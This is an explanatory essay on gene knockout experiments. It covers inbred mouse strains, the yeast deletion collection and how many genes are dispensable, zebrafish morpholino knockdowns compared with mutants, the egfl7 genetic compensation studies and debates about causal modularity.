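The case for a standard strain is that genetically identical animals vary less, so researchers can detect a smaller effect with the same number of mice, and that other laboratories can order the same mice and repeat the experiment. The Tp53 rat study defends inbred strains on these grounds. The researchers moved a disabled copy of Tp53, a gene that protects against cancer, from a genetically mixed stock into an inbred strain. The inbred rats tended to get tumours of the bone and brain, while the mixed stock had more in the liver and blood. The inbred rats are therefore better for studying bone cancer, even though they are a poor guide to which cancers the mutation causes in rats generally.

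B6 is sometimes the more sensitive choice. The review of strain differences cites a study in which some effects of deleting Fmr1, the gene behind fragile X syndrome, were easier to detect on B6 than on another common strain.

Strain names are not always accurate, though. *Improved genetic quality control required to ensure mouse models' rigor* (Beckwith) summarises a survey of 611 samples from 341 engineered strains in major repositories. The engineered mutation was generally present, but about half of the samples differed genetically from what their names implied, and only about 20 per cent of the strains fully matched. Many of the discrepancies were minor. Better testing could fix this, so the survey is a reason to standardise more carefully, not to avoid using a single strain.

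The more serious objection is that repeating an experiment in B6 only makes the answer about B6 more precise. Suppose a researcher wants the average effect over many strains. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between strains, σ the standard deviation of the trait among mice of the same strain and genotype, S the number of strains and n the total number of mice of each genotype. The expected squared error of the estimate is

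τ²/S + 2σ²/n.

Adding mice within a strain reduces the error from variation among individual mice (σ), but not the error from variation in the knockout's effect across strains (τ). Suppose τ is half of σ, and the researcher has 24 carriers and 24 controls. If all the mice come from one strain, the typical error in the estimated average effect across strains is √(0.25 + 0.083)σ = 0.58σ. With eight carriers and eight controls from each of three strains, it is √(0.083 + 0.083)σ = 0.41σ. Both designs use 48 mice and compare littermates within each strain, but the three-strain design estimates the effect in each strain less precisely and requires more crosses.

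One strain is probably the right choice for studying how the loss of a gene leads to a defect that appears in B6, because the experimenter needs many similar animals to follow the steps. It is a weak basis for claims about mice in general or about people. Mark Zylka, a biologist who was not involved in the Chd8 study, told The Transmitter that inconsistent results could lead researchers to wrongly reject mouse models of autism genes. The results might differ because the knockout has an effect in one strain and none in another.

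Palmer told BioWorld that a single strain is probably not enough, but that he was not suggesting people need to use 30. The number of strains needed depends on τ, which a researcher can't estimate without testing at least a few.

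## Yeast gene deletions across growth conditions

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, is a single-celled fungus with about 6,000 genes. Its cells can live as haploids, with one copy of each gene, or as diploids, with two. Experimenters can test whether a deletion matters in a new condition within days by changing the growth medium, whereas testing a mouse deletion on a new diet requires breeding more mice. Researchers have deleted nearly all of the yeast genes, one per strain, and grown the strains in hundreds of conditions.

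Yeast cells in ordinary laboratory broth survive about four in five single-gene deletions. Yet 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affect growth in at least one of the conditions researchers have tried. Both figures depend on which broth and strain researchers choose and how large an effect they count.

### One strain for each gene

Work on the collection began in 1998, as Giaever and Nislow (2014) recount in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*. An international group of laboratories replaced each gene, from start codon to stop codon, with a drug-resistance gene, much as in the classic method for mice. The replacement DNA also carried two barcodes, 20-nucleotide sequences that differ from strain to strain.

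The group deleted one of a gene's two copies in diploid cells. Diploid yeast can form four haploid spores, two of which inherit the deletion. If those two never grew, the group classed the gene as essential. If they did grow, the group mated haploid deletion strains of opposite mating types to make a diploid lacking both copies. For essential genes, the collection therefore contains only diploid strains missing one copy.

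*Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (Winzeler et al., 1999) reported on the first 2,026 genes, 17 per cent of which were essential in rich medium, a broth of yeast extract, digested protein and glucose. *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (Giaever, Chu et al., 2002) described a nearly complete set of 5,916 deletions, of which 1,105 (18.7 per cent) were lethal in the same medium. Geneticists had previously identified only about half of these essential genes.

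### Growing thousands of strains in one flask

The barcodes let an experimenter mix all the strains and make them compete. Giaever and colleagues put about 1,000 cells of each viable strain missing both copies of a gene into a flask, gave them about ten generations to recover from the freezer, and moved them to the medium under test. They took samples after 5 and 15 more generations, copied the barcodes and washed them over a chip that carried the matching sequences. The brightness of each spot indicated how common the corresponding strain had become.

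If a deletion strain grows at a fraction r of the normal rate, its share of the cells in the flask falls to 2^(−(1 − r)G) of its starting value while normal cells double G times.

| Growth rate of the strain | Share left after 5 generations | Share left after 15 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent of normal | 97 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 90 per cent of normal | 71 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 50 per cent of normal | 18 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

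Longer competitions therefore reveal smaller effects. Chip readings aren't proportional to the amount of DNA, so they depart from the formula. For a strain growing at 80 per cent of the normal rate, the formula predicts a fourfold drop after ten generations, but the project's calibration gave about threefold.

The experimenter also has to choose a comparison sample. Compared with the starting pool, a strain that grows slowly in every medium will look sensitive to salt after a few days in salty broth. Comparing with the same pool grown for the same number of generations in rich medium isolates the extra effect of the salt. The starting pool is better for testing whether the cell needs a gene in salt, and the pool grown in rich medium is better for testing whether salt makes the gene more important.

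### From 18.7 per cent to 97 per cent

In rich medium, Giaever and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of the viable strains grew slowly, at 12 to 90 per cent of the normal rate. They then tested the pooled strains in six other conditions: high salt, high sorbitol (a sugar alcohol), galactose instead of glucose, an alkaline broth, a minimal medium with few nutrients, and the antifungal drug nystatin. They found 62 deletions that made cells sensitive to salt, 47 of which other researchers had missed in two earlier searches of the genome. Of the 128 deletions that made cells sensitive to alkali, 100 did not make them sensitive to any other condition tested.

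Looking among the genes that yeast switches on in a given condition is a poor way to find the genes it needs there. In galactose, less than 7 per cent of the genes whose activity rose significantly were also needed for normal growth. The figure was 3 per cent in alkali and below 1 per cent in salt and in sorbitol.

Over the following years, researchers tested the collection under many more conditions, most of them involving drugs or other chemicals. Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function*, analysed the largest of these data sets, 1,144 assays that much the same team had published in 2008. The 97 per cent figure comes from that data set, and the table compares it with other counts from the same collection.

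| What researchers tested | What counted as an effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,916 deletions in rich medium | no growth | 18.7 per cent |
| viable two-copy deletions in rich medium | slow growth in the pool | about 15 per cent |
| more than 500 deletions in rich or minimal medium | a measurable growth defect | 40 per cent |
| haploid deletions in sensitive competitions lasting several days | a small growth defect | 45 per cent |
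| about 5,000 apparently non-essential genes in 31 conditions | a large growth defect in at least one | at least 20 per cent |
| nearly all deletions in 1,144 assays | a measurable growth defect in at least one | 97 per cent |

The 2008 team described nearly all genes as essential "for optimal growth" in some condition. That is a much weaker claim than calling them essential, since a gene qualifies even if the strain lacking it grows only slightly slower in one drug at one dose.

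### What the 97 per cent depends on

With this many tests, the threshold for counting an effect matters a great deal. Suppose a strain grows normally in all of 400 independent assays. If the threshold gives one false alarm per 100 assays, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If it gives one per 10,000, the chance is about 4 per cent. Finding an effect in at least one assay for nearly every strain would mean little if the threshold were loose.

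Another complication is that the 2002 study's score measures how unusual a strain's barcode readings are. According to *Analysis Procedure*, part of the study's online supplement, the team calculated how probable each reading would be under that barcode's usual distribution, averaged over the strain's four readings and took the negative logarithm. A strain with very steady readings could therefore score higher for a small growth defect than a strain with erratic readings would for a larger one.

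Good evidence suggests that most of the pattern in the large data set is real. Hillenmeyer and colleagues showed that deletions of genes with related functions tend to affect growth in the same conditions, which random errors would not produce. They also classed a protein complex, a group of proteins that work as a unit, as essential in a condition if more than 80 per cent of its members were needed there. In cisplatin, a drug that damages DNA, the essential complexes included several that repair DNA. But this evidence concerns groups of genes, so it doesn't show that a single gene's weak effect in one assay out of hundreds is real.

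The 1,144 assays also represent fewer than 1,144 different challenges. Genes for moving material around the cell affect growth in many different drugs, probably because they help the cell cope with chemical stress in general. In 2023 Gina Turco and colleagues combined about 14,500 screens of the deletion collection and found that many chemical treatments also starve the cell of tryptophan, an amino acid. A gene needed to cope with low tryptophan could therefore turn up in dozens of drug screens for the same reason.

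The total also combines strains that lack one copy of a gene with strains that lack both. Deutschbauer, Jaramillo and colleagues (2005), in *Mechanisms of Haploinsufficiency Revealed by Genome-Wide Profiling in Yeast*, found that losing one copy slowed growth in rich medium for only about 3 per cent of genes. Over half of these have to do with ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, and many of the defects disappeared in minimal medium, where all the strains grow more slowly. (That 97 per cent of one-copy deletions are harmless in rich medium is a coincidence, and has nothing to do with the other 97 per cent.)

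Strains missing one copy of a gene can help identify a drug's target. If the drug blocks a protein, a strain that makes half the usual amount of that protein grows more slowly than the others, so the slowest strain is often the one missing a copy of the target's gene. The comparison in these strains is between half a dose of the gene and a full dose, while in strains missing both copies it is between none and a full dose. An effect in either kind of strain counts towards the 97 per cent, so that figure doesn't show how many genes have an effect under either comparison alone.

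Finally, a strain can show an effect only if it is still in the flask. Two of the largest screening programmes, one academic and one at the drug company Novartis, used versions of the same collection. Novartis's pools contained about 300 fewer detectable strains with both copies of a gene deleted than the academic ones, probably because the company's pools grew overnight before each experiment and the slow-growing strains were lost.

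Laboratories also get different results. Giaever and Nislow compare screens for genes that yeast needs for respiration. Three groups examining colonies on plates all found the same 176 genes, but these made up only about half of each group's list. A pooled competition found all 176 and about 300 more, which included far more respiration genes than expected by chance. The pool was probably the more sensitive test, so counting only the genes that every laboratory found would have missed real effects.

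### Why cells survive most deletions

The 2008 result suggests that many genes look dispensable only because nobody has tested them in the right condition. This explains why a salt-response gene does nothing in ordinary broth. It explains less well why cells tolerate the loss of genes that do function in rich medium.

Another explanation is that many genes have a duplicate elsewhere in the genome. In a study that Weitzman describes in *Generating robustness*, Zhenglong Gu and colleagues (2003) found that deleting a duplicated gene was less often lethal than deleting a gene without a duplicate. The remaining copy compensated more often when the two copies were more alike, and deleting the more active copy did more harm. Gu and colleagues estimated that duplicates may account for a quarter of the deletions without a phenotype.

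That leaves about three-quarters for other explanations, though the estimate depends on what counts as a duplicate. Giaever and colleagues found a counterpart elsewhere in the genome for only 8.5 per cent of non-essential genes, against 1 per cent of essential ones. Gu's group must have included more distant relatives, since 8.5 per cent of the genes could not explain a quarter of the cases. The collection also leaves out some of the best candidates for the duplicate explanation, because the project's software couldn't design unique DNA for genes that are nearly identical to others. It therefore lacks deletions of ENA1, ENA2 and ENA5, the genes for the main pumps that remove sodium from the cell, even though researchers used it to look for salt-sensitive strains.

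Few duplicate genes can fully replace each other. In high sorbitol, for example, cells without GPD1 grow badly, while cells without its duplicate GPD2 grow normally. If one copy could do everything the other does, mutations that broke the other would do no harm, and that copy would tend to disappear over time. Hillenmeyer and colleagues found that duplicate genes tend to affect growth in the same conditions more than other gene pairs do. If each fully covered for the other, deleting either one would have no effect, so they conclude that the redundancy is partial.

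Cells can also make up for a deleted gene by an unrelated route. Acton, Lee and colleagues (2017) give the example of CPA1 in *Comparative functional genomic screens of three yeast deletion collections reveal unexpected effects*. Cells use this gene to make arginine, an amino acid they can also take up from the broth. In the original collection, cells without CPA1 grew badly only when the broth contained no arginine. In another version of the collection, whose cells also lacked their main arginine importer, deleting CPA1 had severe effects in every broth except minimal medium and one that lacked uracil.

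| | Arginine and uracil in the broth | Arginine but no uracil | Uracil but no arginine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA1 deleted, importer intact | grows normally | grows normally | grows badly |
| CPA1 and importer deleted | grows badly | grows normally | grows badly |

The middle column of the first row comes from a third version of the collection, because the original strains cannot make uracil and need it in the broth. The exception probably arises because the pathway for making uracil produces the same chemical intermediate as CPA1's enzyme. Cells that have to make their own uracil run that pathway and can use some of the intermediate to make arginine. So whether a cell can grow without CPA1 depends on another gene and on whether the broth contains uracil and arginine.

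These explanations overlap. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* compares the number of conditions that harm each deletion strain with the number of second mutations that do, and finds that the genes protecting cells against harmful conditions also tend to protect them against mutations.

### Deleting genes in pairs

Researchers can look for backup genes by deleting genes two at a time. *Double mutations*, by Weitzman, reports that in 2001 Amy Tong and colleagues arranged about 4,700 viable deletion strains in a grid and mated them all with a strain carrying one other deletion. The offspring included a double mutant for each gene on the grid. Repeating this with thousands of partner strains gives a map of which gene pairs matter.

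Reading the map requires a prediction for a pair of genes that have nothing to do with each other. Geneticists usually multiply. If one deletion leaves growth at 0.9 of normal and the other at 0.8, they expect 0.72 for the pair, and the interaction is

ε = f(AB) − f(A) × f(B),

where f is growth relative to normal. If the double mutant grows at 0.4, ε is −0.32, and the cell depends on each gene more when the other is missing. In the earlier table of two interchangeable genes, ε is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, the largest negative value possible. A positive value often means that the genes work in the same pathway. If either deletion alone disables the pathway and cuts growth to 0.8, deleting both may also leave it at 0.8, not 0.64.

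Multiplying the growth of two single mutants is one way to set the expected growth of the double mutant. If two deletions each cut growth to 0.5 of the wild-type level and the double mutant grows at 0.4, the product is 0.25, so the interaction is positive. A researcher who expects the double mutant to grow as well as the worse single mutant would predict 0.5 and call the interaction negative from the same measurements.

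Michael Costanzo and colleagues published a nearly complete map of yeast genetic interactions in 2016. They made more than 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, so about 4 per cent of the combinations differed enough from the prediction to count as interactions. Because deleting an essential gene kills the cell, they used alleles of these genes that work only partly or that fail at high temperature. Essential genes had the most interactions.

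All of these results came from one genetic background and one standard medium. In 2021 Costanzo's group tested 30,000 of the pairs in 14 other conditions. New interactions appeared, often between genes with quite different functions, but most of the known ones stayed the same. Judging by the 2008 results, the effects of single deletions depend much more on the medium than these interactions do. The interactions may be more stable because the genes involved support processes the cell always needs, such as copying its DNA.

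### Essential in one strain and dispensable in another

The parent of the deletion collection is a laboratory strain related to S288c, the first yeast strain to have its genome sequenced. Acton and colleagues calculate that 76 per cent of what databases record about yeast gene function comes from this one genotype, which is unusual for the species. The builders also left out a few genes for making nutrients so that the strains would be easier to manipulate. They assumed this would do no harm, but cells without these genes grow more slowly and survive starvation less well.

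Robin Dowell and colleagues (2010) deleted about 5,100 genes in a second laboratory strain, Σ1278b, and compared the results with the existing S288c collection. They found 894 genes essential in both strains, 44 essential only in Σ1278b and 13 essential only in S288c. So about 6 per cent of the genes essential in at least one strain were dispensable in the other. When the team crossed the strains and counted how many offspring survived without a gene that was essential in only one of them, the proportions usually suggested that several background genes were acting together.

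Later studies used more strains. *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes* reports measurements of 3,786 gene deletions in four strains under 38 conditions. On average, about 18.5 per cent of the deletion phenotypes differed between any two strains. The paper also reports a search of 925 natural yeast isolates for genes whose variants account for differences in growth under the same conditions. In a given condition, these genes were no more likely than others to affect growth when deleted. In Waters' terms, deletions mostly reveal potential difference-makers, and these are largely different genes from the actual difference-makers among wild yeasts.

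Building a new deletion collection for each strain is slow, so researchers increasingly use transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random places in the genome. The experimenter creates millions of cells with different insertions, grows them and sequences the survivors. Few insertions remain in genes that the cells need. Kingma, Dolsma and colleagues use this approach in *Saturated Transposon Analysis in Yeast as a one-step method* to estimate how much each disruption slows growth. However, an insertion near the end of a gene may leave a protein that still works, whereas strains in the deletion collection lack the whole coding sequence.

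Élodie Caudal and colleagues (2022) used transposons to disrupt genes in 39 natural isolates. For 632 of 4,469 genes (about one in seven), disruption had a significantly different effect on growth in at least one isolate than in S288c. About a third of these differences occurred in only one isolate. For most genes, then, S288c is a fair guide to the species in the medium they used, but there is no way to know in advance which genes are exceptions.

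Leopold Parts and colleagues (2021) studied damaged genes rather than deleted ones. They took alleles of 580 essential genes that fail at high temperature and crossed them into ten natural strains. For 149 genes (26 per cent), at least one natural strain carried variants that repaired the growth defect, and usually a single strong variant was responsible. This differs from Dowell's result, probably because a damaged protein still does some of its work and one helpful change can be enough to make up the rest, while a deletion leaves no protein to improve.

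Dispensability also varies between species, but less than one might expect. In fission yeast, a distant relative of budding yeast, a team deleted 98.4 per cent of the genes. Of the genes with a single counterpart in the other species, 83 per cent were either essential in both or dispensable in both.

### Surviving the loss of an essential gene

Some cells can survive losing an essential gene if they acquire another mutation. Gaowen Liu and colleagues (2015) deleted about 1,000 essential genes and looked for rare survivors. They found survivors for about 9 per cent of the genes, and many of these cells had an altered number of chromosomes. Jolanda van Leeuwen and colleagues (2020) tested 728 essential genes, sequenced the survivors to find the mutations responsible, and reported that 124 of the genes (17 per cent) could be bypassed. These 124 genes often had duplicates and were less likely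 than other essential genes to belong to a protein complex.

The 124 genes are still essential in the original genetic background, where a cell without them dies. Each survivor has a new background. This distinction is harder to maintain for a population. Suppose one cell in a million carries a bypass mutation. A single spore without the gene will almost certainly die, but if all 100 million cells in a culture lose the gene, about 100 will survive, and they can refill the flask in a few days. A gene that is essential for a single cell can therefore be dispensable for a large enough culture. For the same reason, the figures of 9 and 17 per cent depend on how many cells the researchers searched and how long they waited.

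### Mutations nobody intended

The same process happens unnoticed in the collection. When a deletion makes a strain grow badly, cells with a mutation that improves growth have an advantage, and after enough generations every cell may carry that mutation. Xinchen Teng and colleagues (2013) found that most deletion strains carried a further mutation that affected how they responded to nutrients or heat. When different laboratories had deleted the same gene, their strains often had mutations in the same second gene, so chance alone can't explain these further mutations.

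Extra chromosomes are another problem. Timothy Hughes and colleagues reported in 2000 that about 8 per cent of the deletion mutants they examined had gained or lost all or part of a chromosome. In 6 of the 11 cases they studied closely, the affected chromosome carried a close relative of the deleted gene. A cell that has lost one gene of a duplicate pair can compensate by gaining an extra copy of the other. A researcher who finds that such a strain grows well may attribute its growth to redundancy in normal yeast, even though the strain has an extra chromosome that normal yeast lacks.

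Some errors come from changes other than the loss of the deleted gene. Giaever and Nislow mention a plate of 96 haploid strains that all carried the same mutation in MSH3, a DNA repair gene. Yeast genes also lie so close together that removing one can damage its neighbour. The deletion of YKL037W slows growth on galactose, probably because it cuts into the start of UGP1, a neighbouring gene that cells need to use galactose.

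As with the mice, researchers can put a working copy of the gene back and see whether the growth defect disappears. This check is weaker when the extra mutation hides a defect, because the strain looks normal before and after. In that case, it is better to make the deletion again and measure growth before the cells adapt. Giaever and Nislow also recommend diploids made from two separate haploids, since a recessive mutation in one parent has no effect unless the other parent carries it too. Yet fewer than 5 per cent of genome-wide screens have used the diploids, partly because haploids are easier to cross.

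### What "dispensable" means

A claim that a gene is dispensable is complete only if it specifies the medium M, the strain S and the largest growth defect t that the speaker is willing to ignore. The gene is then dispensable if

growth of S without the gene in M ≥ (1 − t) × growth of S in M.

About 81 per cent of yeast genes are dispensable in strain S288c grown in rich medium, if any growth at all counts as survival. Changing the medium, the strain or the survival criterion can change whether a particular gene is dispensable. CPA1 is dispensable in a broth with arginine if the strain has a working arginine importer. Replacing S288c with Σ1278b makes 13 essential genes dispensable and 44 other genes essential.

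The right value of t depends on how long the cells will be growing. Someone who brews with a strain for a week can ignore a 1 per cent loss in growth rate, since after 15 generations the strain still has 90 per cent of its share. After 1,000 generations in competition with normal cells, its share would have fallen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Evolution could therefore preserve a gene that had been classed as dispensable in every screen of the collection.

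## Zebrafish knockouts and knockdowns that disagree

Yeast geneticists usually remove a gene's product by deleting the gene. Zebrafish embryos develop outside the mother, so researchers have also long been able to knock a gene down by injecting the fertilised egg with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that sticks to the gene's messenger RNA (mRNA) and stops cells from making protein from it. This knockdown wears off as the embryo grows.

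When newer tools made it easy to disable the same genes permanently, most of the mutants differed from the knockdown fish that researchers had already described, and many looked normal. Some researchers concluded that morpholinos were unreliable. The gene egfl7 is the best-known case in which the mutants were misleading too.

### Losing most of a protein and losing nearly all of it

Cells that line blood vessels release the protein Egfl7. Knocking it down had damaged vessel formation in zebrafish, frogs and human cells, but mice with a disabled Egfl7 gene had no obvious defects. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) compared both methods in zebrafish.

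They made a mutation that shifts the gene's reading frame and puts a stop signal far too early in the mRNA. Cells make little or none of the resulting short protein. Fewer than 5 per cent of fish with two copies of the mutation had a brain haemorrhage at three days old. The mutants' vessels otherwise looked normal, and the fish grew into fertile adults.

Normal embryos that received one nanogram of morpholino lost about 80 per cent of their Egfl7. Two days after fertilisation, 69 per cent of them had no blood circulation. This partial loss seemed to do far more harm than losing nearly all of the protein.

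### Toxicity or compensation

One explanation is that the morpholino was toxic. Morpholinos can have effects unrelated to their target, and high doses often activate p53, a gene that responds to cell damage. If so, vessels hardly need Egfl7, as the mutants suggest. The other explanation is that the mutants compensate for the missing protein and the knockdown fish don't.

To separate these, Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino into fish that lacked working egfl7. The morpholino has almost no Egfl7 to remove in such fish, so any harm it does must come from something else. They mated carriers of the truncating mutation, injected all the embryos, picked out those with damaged vessels and then tested their genes. If toxicity alone caused the damage, about a quarter of the damaged fish should have been mutants.

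| Morpholino dose | Damaged fish | No mutated copy | One mutated copy | Two mutated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanogram | 32 | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.5 nanograms | 42 | 21 | 20 | 1 |

The embryos should have included about equal numbers of mutants, with two mutated copies, and wild-type fish, with none. Mutants were therefore roughly a sixth as likely as wild-type fish to show damage at the higher dose (3/17), and about a twentieth as likely at the lower dose. Of ten fish that looked normal at the lower dose, eight were mutants and two were carriers.

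Carriers have only one working copy of the gene, so they probably start with less Egfl7 and should be more sensitive to a knockdown. At the higher dose, however, they were about a third as likely as wild-type fish to show damage, after adjusting for the expected two carriers per wild-type fish. This makes sense if one mutated copy is enough to start some compensation.

A defender of the toxicity reading could reply that whatever protects the mutants from losing Egfl7 also protects their vessels from poison. Three other results make this unlikely:

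- One nanogram of morpholino did not significantly raise p53 activity, though two and four nanograms did.
- Adding egfl7 mRNA along with the morpholino cut the share of fish without circulation from 69 to 19 per cent.
- A different kind of knockdown also damaged vessels. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) uses a disabled gene-editing protein to block the copying of a gene into RNA. It reduced egfl7 mRNA by about 60 per cent, and a control version aimed at the other DNA strand had no such effect.

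Rossi and colleagues then looked for what protected the mutants. Of more than 6,000 proteins they measured, only Emilin3a differed significantly between mutant and normal embryos, and the mutants had over five times as much of it. Emilins share an important domain with Egfl7 and are also found in the material around cells. Two related emilin genes were also more active in the mutants, but none of the three became more active in fish treated with the morpholino or CRISPRi. The share of knockdown fish without circulation fell to 37 per cent when they were given Emilin2 mRNA and to 35 per cent with Emilin3 mRNA.

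This is good evidence that emilins can partly compensate for the loss of Egfl7, but that ordinary amounts of them aren't enough. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also disabled the emilin genes in the mutants and seen the vessels fail. Rossi and colleagues claim only that the emilins are partly responsible.

The egfl7 result does not show that morpholinos are reliable in general. Blood flow regulates the gene klf2a, and klf2a mutants also have normal vessels. *klf2a sh317 Mutant Zebrafish Do Not Recapitulate Morpholino-Induced Vascular and Haematopoietic Phenotypes* points out that a toxic morpholino could weaken the heart, reducing blood flow and therefore klf2a activity, and that a researcher could mistake the result for a direct effect of losing klf2a. Each gene's morpholino has to be tested in mutants. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations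 and angiogenesis* reports this test for tmem33, and the morpholino again stunted the mutants' vessels less than their siblings'.

Rossi and colleagues recommend using a dose that neither activates p53 nor causes extra defects in fish that lack the gene. This is sensible, but it means a researcher needs the mutant to trust the knockdown.

### Broken mRNA as the trigger

In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) studied mutations in six zebrafish genes, each of which raised the activity of one or more related genes. They found that the loss of the protein did not trigger this increase. For four of the genes, including egfl7, they injected the mutants with normal mRNA for the disabled gene to replace the missing protein, and the related genes stayed just as active.

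Cells have a quality-control system that destroys mRNA with a stop signal in the wrong place. El-Brolosy and colleagues proposed that this destruction triggers the response, which they call transcriptional adaptation. Several experiments support them:

- Two mutations that introduced an early stop signal but left mRNA levels nearly normal did not raise the related genes.
- Disabling upf1, a gene the quality-control system needs, stopped the response in the three kinds of mutant tested.
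- Injecting normal embryos with RNA that cells quickly break down raised the related genes, even though no gene was damaged. A version that resisted breakdown did not.

The most informative control is to delete the whole gene or its promoter. A truncating mutation and a complete deletion both remove the protein, but the deletion leaves no faulty mRNA for the cell to destroy. If the missing protein triggered compensation, both should produce it. But fish with the whole egfl7 gene deleted had pronounced vessel defects, and such deletions in three other zebrafish genes did not increase expression of the related genes.

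| Change to egfl7 | Egfl7 protein | Faulty mRNA breaking down | Emilin genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | normal | no | normal | normal |
| morpholino | about 80 per cent lower | no | normal | damaged |
| CRISPRi | probably lower (mRNA down about 60 per cent) | no | normal | damaged |
| truncating mutation | little or none | yes | raised | nearly always normal |
| whole gene deleted | none | no | raised, but less | damaged |

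The deletion is a less reliable control for egfl7 than for the other genes. Expression of the emilin genes still rose somewhat in the deletion mutants, so faulty mRNA can't be the only thing that raises it. Deleting all of egfl7 should also remove the DNA for miR-126, a microRNA (a short RNA that regulates other genes) encoded within it. In 2008 researchers attributed vessel defects in mice with a damaged Egfl7 gene to the loss of miR-126. Rossi and colleagues had found normal amounts of it in their truncating mutants, so some of the difference between the truncated and deleted fish could come from miR-126. The whole set of genes is therefore better evidence for the role of faulty mRNA than egfl7 alone.

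In three types of mutant mouse cell, at least half of the genes with a sequence similar to that of the damaged gene became more active, compared with at most 21 per cent of other genes. El-Brolosy and colleagues suggested that fragments of the destroyed mRNA, or proteins carrying them, reach matching genes in the cell nucleus.

They also suggested that compensation by related genes could explain why, in several inherited diseases, mutations that change a single amino acid are more common among patients than mutations that cut the protein short. Some people with truncating mutations may stay healthy because of this compensation, and so never see a doctor. The usual explanation is that the altered proteins do active harm. Researchers have found healthy people with both copies of EGFL7 disabled, though nobody has shown that emilins protect them.

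### How well the mechanism has held up

Ma and colleagues published a rival proposal at the same time, in 2019. They argued that the early stop signal itself triggers compensation when a protein called Upf3a binds to the intact faulty mRNA. The same group later reported that compensation for another zebrafish gene, leg1a, needs Upf3a but not Upf1.

Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, tested the RNA-breakdown explanation without using an early stop signal. They studied the mouse gene Actg1, which codes for a form of actin, a structural protein. Truncating mutations in Actg1 raise expression of a related gene, Actg2, far more than deleting Actg1 does. When the team cut normal Actg1 mRNA with an enzyme, Actg2 rose within 14 hours, before Actg1 protein visibly fell. They then inserted a self-cutting piece of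 RNA into the Actg1 transcript, and Actg2 rose more than in any of their other experiments. A version with a one-letter change that stopped it cutting itself left Actg1 mRNA at its normal level.

So an early stop signal isn't necessary, at least for Actg1. This doesn't show that leg1a works in the same way, and both mechanisms may exist.

The experiment also shows that the contrast in the egfl7 case, where the knockout triggered compensation and the knockdown didn't, doesn't hold for every knockout and knockdown. A knockdown can trigger compensation if it destroys mRNA, but a morpholino only blocks the mRNA and CRISPRi prevents it from being made. A knockout that leaves no mRNA may trigger little or no compensation.

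El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, identified some of the steps between the broken mRNA and the increase in the related gene's expression. They disabled genes one at a time across the genome in Actg1-mutant mouse cells to find those required for Actg2 expression to rise. The strongest candidate among RNA-binding proteins was ILF3, which moves between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. Without ILF3, Actg2 expression fell in mutant cells but not in normal ones, and cells still destroyed the faulty mRNA. The team also found a stretch of 75 nucleotides in Actg1 mRNA that closely matches part of Actg2. Adding this fragment to normal cells was enough to raise Actg2 expression.

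To see how common the response is, they disabled 84 genes in human cells, once by cutting the DNA, which tends to produce faulty mRNA, and once by CRISPRi, which does not. They found 754 pairs in which cutting one gene raised another's expression at least 1.5-fold, and at least 1.5-fold more than CRISPRi did. Expression of most of the raised genes fell when the cells lost ILF3. They tested five of the pairs individually and confirmed all five, but caution that each of the others needs its own test.

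That is strong support for RNA breakdown as a trigger in animal cells, but weaker support for any particular step in egfl7, because the detailed work used other genes, mostly in cultured cells. The mechanism also does not seem to be universal. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, a study of wild yeast, reports signs that the cells destroy faulty mRNA but no sign that related genes respond. The yeast duplicates that cover for deleted genes may therefore do so by other means.

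### Did the mutation change how the fish works?

Mitchell challenges modularity by arguing that gene networks can reorganise after a deletion. Modularity is the interventionists' assumption that an experimenter can override what normally sets one variable without changing any other causal relation.

Mitchell accepts that a simple backup copy poses little difficulty, because researchers can find it and remove it too. But if a gene's loss has no effect even after researchers have removed all its backups, the whole network may have reorganised, and a knockout would then reveal little about how the network's parts interact in a normal animal. Boone compares a backup to a spare carburettor, and reorganisation to a petrol engine that turns itself into a diesel when its spark plugs fail.

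Boone argues that the apparent reorganisation is often feedback. The evidence comes from experiments by Swensen and Bean (2005) on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire in bursts. The bursts depend on sodium flowing into the cell, but they continue when a drug blocks up to about half of this flow. The drug changes the shape of the cell's electrical signal, which reduces the flow of potassium out of the cell and so makes up for the lost sodium. Potassium still affects bursting by the same rule, and only the amount flowing out has changed. Purkinje cells also burst in mice born without one type of sodium channel, but mostly because more calcium flows in. In both cases the compensating changes are effects of the intervention, which modularity allows.

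The egfl7 fish don't fit Mitchell's description very well. The evidence can be put in a simple model with invented numbers. Let E be the amount of Egfl7, M the contribution of emilins, and D the amount of faulty mRNA that cells are destroying, from 0 to 1. Suppose that

M = 0.2 + 0.8D,

and that vessels form normally if E + M is at least 0.6. A normal fish has E = 1 and D = 0, so its total is 1.2. The morpholino lowers E to 0.2 and leaves D at 0, so the total is 0.4 and the vessels fail. The truncating mutation lowers E to 0 but raises D to 1, so the total is 1 and the vessels form. Deleting the gene puts both E and D at 0, for a total of 0.2.

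The same two rules apply to all four fish, so nothing has reorganised in Mitchell's sense. The rescue experiment supports this, because extra emilin also helped knockdown fish, which had no mutation to reorganise them. The model is too simple to explain why emilins rose a little in the deleted fish, and a fuller model might need a rule that changes. Mitchell's warning about inference still holds, since anyone who had studied only the truncating mutants would have concluded that vessels don't need Egfl7.

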